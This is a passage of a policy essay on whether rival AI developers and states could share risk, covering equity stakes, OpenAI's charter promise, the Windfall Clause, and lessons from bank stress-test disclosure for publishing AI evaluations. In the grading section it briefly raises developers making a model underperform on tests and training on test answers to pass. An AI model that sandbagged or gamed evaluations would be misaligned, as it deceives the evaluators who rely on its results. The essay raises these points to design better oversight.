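
The example also assumes that nothing else slows the leader down. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. A follower with several times as much computing power could run more researchers and might overtake a leader with slightly better ones. The follower could also steal the leader's model and start from the same point. In June, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, but several stronger models have come out since.

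The precision of tests matters much more if a permanent lead is possible. Suppose the company that is ahead today will certainly win, but the only public evidence is a score with a 61% chance of identifying it. The surplus from a deal in the two-power model would still be about 9,680 units, compared with 3,688 after the 95% accurate test described earlier. The companies could therefore still share risk because current scores are so uncertain, provided neither secretly knew it was ahead.

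Reliable evidence that only one rival's systems could do AI research on their own would do the most damage to a risk-sharing deal. Tests of long software and research tasks come closest to providing that evidence, but METR's estimates of the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

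## The sharing arrangements AI rivals have made, and how their terms moved

Some AI rivals own part of a competitor and will profit if that competitor wins. These stakes are the closest thing the industry has to insurance, as no rivals have announced a sharing deal like the one in the two-power model. Enough of the stakes' prices are public to show how the terms have changed.

### Shares in a competitor

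Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Afterward, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Both sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Microsoft and Nvidia also own shares, but Anthropic's prospectus identified only Amazon and Google as major shareholders, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. This implies that Microsoft and Nvidia each hold less than 5%.

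Some of the same companies have invested in OpenAI. Microsoft's 27% stake was worth $135 billion in October 2025, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and Nvidia committed $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The table shows the estimated stakes those sums would buy at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion.

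| Holder | Stake in Anthropic, November 2026 | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, worth $161 billion | About 6%, if it pays in full |
| Google | 13.4%, worth $147 billion | None reported |
| Microsoft | Under 5% | 24% in September 2026 |
| Nvidia | Under 5% | About 3.5%, if it pays in full |

The Anthropic percentages are based only on existing shares. Google's shares are worth about a tenth of the company's full valuation of $1.5 trillion, which includes employees' stock options.

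Owning a tenth of a competitor is enough to insure a very cautious rival. Suppose two laboratories compete for the prizes in the two-power model, with even odds and logarithmic utility, and the first owns a tenth of the second. If the second wins, the first receives 1,000 of the 10,000 units, plus the one unit a loser keeps. Its certainty equivalent rises from 100 units to about 3,160. If news then cut its chance of winning to 10%, its certainty equivalent would still be about 1,260 units, compared with 2.5 without the shares. The shares protect it because it bought them before the news.

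The second laboratory has no such protection. It gets nothing extra if the first one wins, and it keeps only 9,000 units if it wins itself. It received cash for the shares, but if it spent that cash on the race, little will remain if it loses. Google's stake in Anthropic therefore insures Google against an Anthropic victory, but it doesn't insure Anthropic against a Google victory or Google against an OpenAI victory.

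A stake also gives its holder less reason to sign a full sharing deal. With the shares, the first laboratory would refuse an even split if its chance of winning were above 70%, rather than above 92% without them.

In mid-November Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth only about 5% of Amazon's own market value, and Google's only about 4% of its parent company's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. But the payout would be largest when the owners most needed it. If Anthropic pulled so far ahead that its value rose tenfold, Amazon's stake would be worth about $1.6 trillion, more than half of Amazon's own market value that month. Amazon also holds convertible loans to Anthropic, and exchanging them all for shares would raise its stake to 23.6%.

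Anthropic might not pay out after a decisive victory. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven founders control the company through a special share. An investor would have to rely on the founders' goodwill or the courts to get its part of the winnings.

The investors may have bought the shares to win a large customer rather than as insurance. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, mostly to rent computing power. Anthropic described its cloud partners as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

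The people who would decide whether Anthropic signed a sharing deal are probably less insured than its outside shareholders. Its founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia can profit from either Anthropic or OpenAI, but a founder whose wealth is mostly in one company depends on that company's success.

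### What the prices show

In September 2025 Anthropic announced that new investors had valued it at $183 billion. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion the next month, judging by the price of Microsoft's stake. The table covers both companies from then on.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's part of the combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | $183 billion | $500 billion | 27% |
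| March–June 2026 | $965 billion (June) | $852 billion (March) | 53% |
| Early November 2026 | $1.2–1.3 trillion (under discussion) | $1.25 trillion | 49–51% |
| 19 November 2026, offering price | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion | 55% |
| 19 November 2026, close of trading | $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion | 58% |

Anthropic's June figure, from Fortune (2026), is three months newer than the OpenAI price beside it, so that row probably overstates Anthropic's position. The early November figures, from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, are more comparable because they date from the same week. The last two rows use the Anthropic prices in Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

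Between autumn 2025 and early November 2026, Anthropic's value rose almost sevenfold. Much of this came from growth in the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI, which rose by a factor of 3.7. If Anthropic had kept its original 27% of that total, it would have been worth about $670 billion in November instead of roughly $1.25 trillion. The difference came from Anthropic's gain relative to OpenAI.

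If each company's share of the combined value were its chance of winning, the surplus from a sharing deal in the two-power model would have been about 9,140 units in autumn 2025 and 9,800 in early November 2026, when the companies were level. Even with one company's share at 58%, it would have been about 9,740. On this reading, a year of public news made a deal between OpenAI and Anthropic slightly easier, so the Hirshleifer effect does not explain why they have none.

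Valuations are poor estimates of the odds. They include ordinary profits that a company could earn without winning any decisive race. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That difference alone could explain Anthropic's higher valuation. New money also raises a company's valuation. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March included $122 billion that investors had just put in. A share price also leaves out any future in which the company wins but its shareholders are never paid.

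Investors' mood matters too. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and in late October investors were discussing $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion for Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*. Both figures fell within weeks as investors worried about the cost of data centres and political resistance to building them. Those worries are more about how much AI companies will be worth in total than about which one will win. Anthropic's price then recovered in the same month that its Fable 5.2 model set a record on Epoch's index. Nobody can say how much of the recovery came from the model rather than a change in mood.

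Companies that hedged later did pay more. Google had put about $23 billion into Anthropic before the public offering, about $14 for each share it then owned. In November it bought about $10 billion more at $83 a share. Part of the increase reflects the larger total, and each share now entitles Google to more if Anthropic does well.

Google could still buy at the higher price, and the public bought another $81.3 billion of shares, so the higher price is not in itself the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer expected news to do little harm where people can trade continuously, and Anthropic's shares can now be traded almost continuously. But a stock exchange does not help a government, or a laboratory that has already spent its money on chips.

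Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI is a better case of two competitors renegotiating how to share gains. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) traces the changes, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up control of OpenAI, which agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services. Under an April 2026 agreement, OpenAI can use other cloud providers and will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a limit. TechCrunch put that share at 20%, though neither company has confirmed the figure. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has fallen from 27% to 24%, and Microsoft did not explain why.

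The limit on payments weakens the insurance. If OpenAI won an enormous prize, Microsoft's revenue from the agreement would stop at the agreed maximum, and any further gain would have to come from its shares. The new terms fit the model's prediction that a company with better prospects demands more, but they also fit the simpler explanation that OpenAI needed more suppliers and Microsoft wanted guaranteed sales. Microsoft has since hedged with a stake in Anthropic. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reported that Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on that stake in a single quarter.

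### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance" of success within two years, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

The promise was meant to prevent a dangerous race late in AI development. In the race model, a leader takes more precautions when its closest competitor is further behind, so a second-placed laboratory that withdrew could make everyone safer. But the charter did not say what OpenAI would get in return. It left the details for OpenAI and the other project to negotiate once they knew OpenAI was likely to lose. By then the other project would have little reason to share its gains, except to secure OpenAI's chips, researchers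 and withdrawal from the race.

Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not include the promise. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

One possible explanation is that the promise was easy to keep while no rival was close and became hard to keep once Anthropic caught up. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI was also rewriting its principles more generally and placing less emphasis on AGI. If the explanation is right, this is an example of weak enforcement, because news made the promise harder to keep and OpenAI could drop it without anyone's consent.

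### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers would promise, before anyone knows who will win, to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The losers would not receive the money, but they would benefit to the extent that they valued those causes more than the winner's profits.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to Armstrong's race model. In their version the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody can benefit from the others' promises while staying out. If the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize, and donated money is worth a fraction *d* less to the companies than money they keep, then enmity falls from *e* to

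*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

With lower enmity, the leader takes more precautions.

Suppose enmity is 0.5, the companies pledge half the prize, and *d* is 0.2. Effective enmity then falls to about 0.28. The table gives each company's payoff, on the model's scale from 0 to 1, when both already know the gap between their capabilities.

| Gap in capability | Leader, no clause | Leader, with clause | Other company, no clause | Other company, with clause |
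|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

With a gap of 0.2, the clause raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader gives away half the prize but still gains, because the prize is much more likely to survive. With a gap of 0.6, the leader would take full precautions even without the clause, so the clause only makes the leader worse off.

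Bova and colleagues found that companies often accept a wider range of clauses once capabilities become public, whereas in the two-power model public news narrows the acceptable divisions on average. The results differ because these companies don't mind risk in itself. They sign to make a disaster less likely, and news of a close race gives them more reason to sign.

Bova and colleagues also concluded that companies would rarely want to withdraw from an early clause once they knew everyone's position. The more unequal the companies are likely to be, the more often the leader would want to withdraw. In the example, the leader prefers the clause only if the gap is below 0.45. The gap exceeds 0.45 only 1% of the time if the two companies' capabilities can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, but 60% of the time if they can be anywhere between 0 and 2.

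No AI developer has announced that it has signed a Windfall Clause. The proposal relied partly on the idea that promising to give away a huge windfall would cost little at the time of the promise, because such a windfall was unlikely. That argument was easier to make in 2020 than it is now for a company worth $1.75 trillion. News that the total gains from AI are growing can therefore discourage a pledge even when it reveals nothing about who will win.

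### The accord and the dialogue of September 2026

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on advanced AI at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Earlier that month, after a summit between Trump and China's president Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the subject. Reuters reported that China also said the two sides had agreed to an AI dialogue.

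As reported, neither arrangement divides profits, resources or power. Both mainly address accidents and loss of control, which are shared risks that rivals cannot insure one another against. The incident channel could still help rivals reach a sharing deal later, because evidence that racing is dangerous makes a leader more willing to accept equal terms in the two-power model.

### Why there may be no deals

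No full sharing deal exists, so nobody has observed public news ending or preventing one. The absence of such deals is weak evidence for the Hirshleifer effect, because several other obstacles could explain it.

Antitrust law is an obvious obstacle for companies, because competitors who pool their profits have less reason to compete. American law restricts such agreements whether or not anyone knows who is ahead. Lichtenberg reported that Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into the existing stakes when she headed the Federal Trade Commission, said they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had concerned regulators. Antitrust law could explain why companies buy non-voting shares in one another but do not agree to pool their profits, though it cannot explain why the United States and China have no deal.

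Between states, enforcement is a more likely obstacle. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other countries, distinguishes benefits, such as money or monitored access to AI models, from real power, such as control over how the most advanced systems develop. China might want power before giving up its most advanced AI programme, because the United States could later withdraw the benefits. The essay suggests building trust through small, reversible steps, or placing valuable resources with a third party as a guarantee. It warns that these methods may fail when one country is close to a decisive advantage and could break its promises with few consequences. Other countries that believed a rival was this close might refuse any deal, even if they were wrong.

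In that case, public news of an American lead would prevent a deal because the weaker side didn't expect to be paid, not because the favourite no longer needed insurance.

Rivals may fail to agree much earlier, while the odds are still even, if they suspect each other of planning to cheat or are too confident of winning. Google's purchase of another $10 billion of Anthropic shares suggests that it isn't certain of beating Anthropic, although it may simply have considered the shares a good investment.

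Negotiations would help to separate these explanations by showing who refused and what changed their mind:

| Explanation | Who would refuse | What could make a deal possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hirshleifer effect | The favourite | News that makes the odds more even |
| Antitrust law | Companies' lawyers, whatever the odds | A legal exemption |
| Weak enforcement | The side that expects to lose | A way to bind the winner |
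| Distrust | Either side | Inspection, or a record of kept promises |
| Overconfidence | Both sides | A public test that corrects their estimates |

So far no AI company or government has disclosed that it offered a rival such a deal, or that it turned one down.

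## Publishing later or in less detail: bank stress tests and AI evaluations

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators had to decide how much to tell the public about which banks were weak. American supervisors traditionally kept their examinations of individual banks confidential, but in May 2009 the Federal Reserve published stress-test results for 19 of the largest banks. A stress test estimates how much capital, its cushion against losses, a bank would have left after a severe recession. The Federal Reserve did not name the banks that had borrowed from its special lending facilities.

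Banks also insure one another, for instance by holding deposits at other banks that they can withdraw when their own customers want cash. In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2013), Goldstein and Sapra use Hirshleifer's argument to argue that a bank can no longer insure itself against trouble once everyone knows it is in trouble. They still favored publication on the whole, because it helps investors avoid reckless banks and holds regulators accountable. Publishing AI evaluations involves a similar choice, since results that reveal a danger may also reveal which rival is likely to win.

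### How one grade can preserve insurance

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) modelled the regulator's choice. Each bank owns an asset whose value depends partly on the bank's strength, which the regulator can measure, and partly on luck. A bank that ends up with too little money suffers an extra loss, perhaps because it cannot pay its debts. It can avoid this risk by selling the asset to investors at a fixed price before anyone knows whether it will be lucky.

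Suppose each bank needs $100 million. A strong bank's asset is worth $130 million on average, a middling bank's $80 million and a weak bank's $60 million. Luck then adds or subtracts $45 million with equal probability, so any bank that keeps its asset has a 50% chance of falling short.

In good times, half the banks are strong and half are middling. If nobody can tell them apart, investors will pay the average value of $105 million for any bank's asset, which is enough for every bank to avoid a shortfall. If the regulator publishes each bank's strength, a middling bank can get only $80 million. Selling at that price would guarantee a shortfall, so the bank keeps the asset and gambles.

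In bad times, a third of the banks are strong, a third are middling and a third are weak, and the average asset is worth only $90 million. Without news, investors won't pay $100 million, so every bank gambles. The regulator can restart the market by passing all the strong and middling banks and a randomly chosen quarter of the weak ones. The assets of the banks that pass are then worth exactly $100 million on average.

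| What the regulator publishes | Banks that fall short in good times | Banks that fall short in bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Every bank's strength | 25% | 33% |
| The best pass-or-fail grade | 0% | 12.5% |

Investors know that some weak banks pass, so the grade doesn't deceive them, and they pay a price that is right on average. Strong banks receive less than their assets are worth, which is how they insure the weak ones.

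The best way to grade banks sometimes passes the weakest and fails the middling ones. Passing a weaker bank uses up more of the strong banks' surplus, but that bank may also be much more likely to fall short without insurance. Goldstein and Leitner ranked banks by the benefit of passing each one relative to the surplus it uses up, and the ranking depends on what kind of bad luck banks face.

### When the banks already know their strength

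Publishing nothing works less well if each bank knows its own condition. Suppose the extra loss from falling short is $40 million. A strong bank then loses $20 million on average by gambling on its asset instead of selling it, so it will sell for $110 million or more. Investors offer only $105 million in good times, so the strong bank refuses. Investors realize that only middling banks would accept, and the market collapses through adverse selection. Half of all banks fall short, twice as many as if the regulator had published everything.

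A grade can still do better than full publication. If the regulator passes the strong banks and two-thirds of the middling ones, the average asset among the banks that pass is worth $110 million, so strong banks are willing to sell. Only about 8% of all banks fall short.

When strong banks differ among themselves, the regulator may need several passing grades, because the strongest will refuse a price that the others accept. In Goldstein and Leitner's solution, the weakest banks that get help share a grade with the strongest bank, and so sell for more than banks in better condition. A bank could exploit this by making itself look weaker. If banks can do this and the regulator cannot assign grades at random, grades rise with strength under the optimal policy, and in some cases full publication is the only optimal policy.

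AI developers could easily exploit a grading system that rewards weak results, because a company can make its model underperform on a test. Any grading system for AI should therefore avoid such rewards.

### What happened when regulators published

Published stress tests gave investors new information. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, studied nine American announcements between 2009 and 2015. They measured how far each bank's shares moved in either direction, after allowing for the wider market, because gains at some banks can cancel out losses at others. Outside the crisis year of 2009, tested banks' shares moved by about 2.0% around an announcement, compared with 1.3% at other times.

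Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance*, examined 12 American and European tests. A bank's shares rose 0.5% on average when it passed and fell 1.7% when it failed. A statistical model using information available the day after regulators announced a test correctly predicted 8 of 10 failures and 210 of 218 passes.

The amount of detail also mattered. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found that before the 2009 results appeared, investors had largely worked out which banks would need more capital, but they reacted to how much each bank needed. Investors would therefore have learned much less from a simple pass or fail than they did from the published figures.

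It is harder to establish whether publication damaged insurance. Flannery and colleagues looked for a fall in short-term borrowing between banks, but found that the banks with the longest history of testing had increased their borrowing relative to other banks. For banks that did badly in the tests, borrowing did not fall significantly or become more expensive.

This is evidence against a large Hirshleifer effect in banking, but one would have been hard to detect because few banks failed after 2009 and banks held such large reserves that they had little need to borrow from one another. Flannery and colleagues warned that the results might differ in a crisis. The case for vague grades is therefore mainly theoretical, while publication has had at least one visible benefit. Ahnert and colleagues found that banks likely to fail the test raised more capital in the six months before the results.

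### Signing before the test

AI rivals could avoid the problem by signing a sharing deal first and publishing everything afterward, which is the order Hirshleifer thought would make news harmless. Outsiders would still get the full results. But the rivals would have to sign before anyone ran the test, since otherwise one side might already know it was ahead.

The main difficulty is that a treaty between two powers could take years to negotiate, while AI companies release new models every few months. Nobody should postpone a test for dangerous behaviour that long. Rivals could more safely postpone head-to-head comparisons of their systems and continue testing each one for danger.

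The two-power model gives a rough estimate of how much danger would justify publishing immediately. At even odds, publishing a 95% accurate test before the deal reduces the deal's value to each country from 5,000 units to 3,880. If publishing first would also prevent a catastrophe that would leave each country with one unit, it is better when the chance of that catastrophe is more than about 3% with logarithmic utility, or about 15% with square-root utility.

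The answer depends heavily on how much the countries fear ruin, but even the higher figure is conceivable for a test of a very dangerous system. Most tests would prevent far less risk, and a delay of a few weeks would add back only a small part of it.

### A pass instead of a score

An evaluator could also publish only whether each system meets a safety standard. If both rivals pass, and a pass is equally likely whichever side is going to win, the odds stay even and the surplus from a deal stays at 9,800 units. A detailed score that raised one side's chance of winning to 95% would reduce the surplus to 3,688 units.

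However, a safety threshold can reveal the ranking if it measures what a system is able to do. Suppose the eventual winner has an 80% chance of having built a system capable of serious cyber attacks, and the eventual loser a 40% chance. If an evaluator reports that only one side has such a system, that side's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 86%, and the surplus falls to about 7,310 units. The average surplus over all possible reports is about 8,410 units, so even this crude test removes a seventh of the surplus on average. Very cautious countries would still accept an even split after any of these reports, but a favourite with square-root utility would refuse one if its chance of winning were 86%.

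The evaluator would do better to judge whether each developer's precautions are adequate for what its system can do. A weak system with poor safeguards could then fail while a powerful one with excellent safeguards passed, so the result would reveal less about who is ahead.

In the bank model, the regulator also deliberately passes some weak banks, which would be a mistake for AI safety. An investor who buys from many banks can offset losses on weak ones with gains on strong ones. Danger doesn't average out, because a hospital disabled by one unsafe system isn't helped by another system being safe. An AI grade can be vague about which system is more capable, but it has to be accurate about whether each is safe.

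Developers may also learn to pass the test without making their systems safer. Leitner and Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, found that banks game a test when they know the regulator's model, but may avoid socially useful investments if they don't know it and fear failing. American regulators disagree about how much to disclose. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve invited comment on its stress-test models and proposed to make the tests more transparent (Federal Reserve, 2025). Michael Barr, one of its governors, objected that this was like "handing out the questions to the test in advance", according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

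For AI, evaluators could publish the standard and the kinds of danger they test for but keep the individual tasks secret. Developers would know what they had to achieve but couldn't train a model on the answers.

Averaging is another way to publish less detail. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes a proposal to average stress-test results over two years, so that banks' capital requirements would change less from year to year. Averaging AI scores over several months would hide leads that last only a few weeks. But it would reduce measurement error, so a lasting lead might become easier to see.

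### What outsiders need to know

A pass may not tell outsiders enough for them to protect themselves. An electricity company needs to know what kinds of cyber attack are now possible, though it may not need to know whose model can carry them out. Goldstein and Sapra recommended publishing combined results for all banks when the aim is to protect the whole financial system. An AI evaluator could similarly report that at least one leading system can carry out a certain attack.

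With only two rivals, this report would not keep the developers anonymous. A developer whose own system cannot carry out the attack would realize that its rival's can. The rival would learn nothing about the developer's system, so the report would give private information to the side that is behind. With six developers, the same report would reveal much less about any one of them. Combined results therefore suit an industry with several competitors better than a contest between two powers.

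### Why silence may not last

The leader may want to publish results that an evaluator withholds. Goldstein and Leitner noted that a strong firm ignores the harm its disclosure does to weaker firms, which lose the chance to share risk. Such disclosure can start unravelling, which eventually makes silence as informative as publication.

Suppose a test puts a developer's odds of winning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, each equally likely, and the developer can prove its result. If it stays silent, its rival might at first assume the average of 50%. A developer with odds of 70% or 90% would therefore publish to get better terms. The rival would then take silence to mean odds of 50% or less, averaging 30%, so a developer at 50% would publish too. That would lower the average for silent developers to 20%, so a developer at 30% would also publish. In the end only a developer at 10% stays silent,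 and everyone can infer its result from its silence.

Unravelling stops early if the rival isn't sure that a result exists. If there is an even chance that the developer has not run the test, a rival that sees no result would put the developer's odds at about 41%. Developers at 10% or 30% can then stay silent without revealing their odds.

Rivals could instead promise, before testing, not to publish comparisons, but whichever came out ahead would want to break the promise. In the two-power model, a country that proved it had a 90% chance of winning would receive about 6,990 units instead of 5,000 if the two divided the surplus equally. A penalty would have to be almost 2,000 units to deter it from publishing.

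Banks have revealed results that a regulator withheld, though not in the way this theory predicts. In 2011 the Federal Reserve described its review of banks' plans for dividends and other payments without saying which plans it had rejected. Flannery and colleagues report that some of the rejected banks then disclosed their rejections themselves. They may have had to explain to shareholders why dividends were not rising. An AI company could face similar pressure to explain a delayed release.

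### Giving the full results only to a regulator

Developers could give detailed results to a regulator or to an embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside the company with access to unreleased systems. Either could demand changes to a dangerous system without publishing a score. This resembles traditional bank supervision and has similar weaknesses.

Competitors can often see what a regulator does even when they cannot see why. If the regulator suddenly stopped one company from releasing a model, rivals would conclude either that the model was dangerous or that it was unusually capable. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015) analyses a regulator that keeps its findings secret but intervenes in public. To get honest reports from banks, the regulator must sometimes treat them more leniently than their risks justify. If it publishes its findings instead, it has to spend more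 on monitoring and imposes excessive capital requirements.

In that model, publishing is better when the regulator's measurements are inaccurate. AI evaluators have this problem, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Publishing methods and results would let other researchers find mistakes that a single regulator might miss.

Secrecy can also hide a regulator's own failures. Goldstein and Sapra give the example of American savings and loan associations in the 1980s, which valued their mortgages at the original price while rising interest rates made the associations insolvent. Market prices would arguably have exposed the problem earlier, when it was cheaper to fix. They also contrast the American stress test of 2009, which is widely considered a success, with a European one in 2010 that had little credibility. The American regulators announced beforehand what a bank had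 to do to pass and what would happen if it failed.

When the Federal Reserve planned to limit what it published about its Covid-19 stress tests, the economists Schoenholtz and Cecchetti objected in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that anything short of full transparency risked financial instability. They argued that disclosure is the main point of a stress test. Disclosure could also be the main point of an AI evaluation if the evaluation is mainly meant to put public pressure on a careless developer. If it is meant to help engineers fix a fault before release, a confidential report may be enough.

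A national regulator is not neutral between two states. If American companies report only to the American government, it learns more about its own odds of winning while China learns nothing, and private information does the most damage to a deal when only one side has it. The two governments would need a joint body that both trusted to keep secrets from both of them, which is much harder to set up than a domestic regulator.

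### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, combines publication with confidential reports. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but they may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and the public has no right to see those summaries. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach.

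The European Union's AI Act relies more on confidential reporting. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and document the results, and the EU's AI Office can demand the documents. Developers do not have to publish these documents, but they must publish a summary of the data they used for training.

These laws concern whether a model is dangerous, not how it compares with a competitor's. Companies publish most comparative scores by choice, to attract customers and investors. A deal to share risk would therefore not require weaker safety laws, but it might require competitors to stop advertising their lead. Antitrust authorities could object, because customers use the scores to choose between products.

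### Checking a deal without revealing who is ahead

Rivals must check that the other side is keeping to a sharing deal, but inspections may reveal what they were trying to keep secret. An inspector who counts a country's AI chips, for instance, learns a lot about its chances of winning.

Inspections do the least harm if they start after both sides have signed. Even then, the favourite could be tempted to leave after hearing the results. If an inspection raised its odds to 95%, it would value the race at 6,310 units, compared with 5,000 from an even split. The penalty for leaving would have to be at least 1,310 units, so the rivals would need to put money or other assets beyond their own control before the inspectors arrived.

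Inspectors could also report only yes-or-no answers, such as whether a country has stayed below an agreed limit on computing power. Aarne and Petrie studied devices inside AI chips that might let inspectors make such checks without seeing what the chips were doing. But each side would first have to declare how many chips it had, and the other would want to check for undeclared data centres. Rivals who trust each other less will want to see more, which makes it harder to keep the ranking secret.
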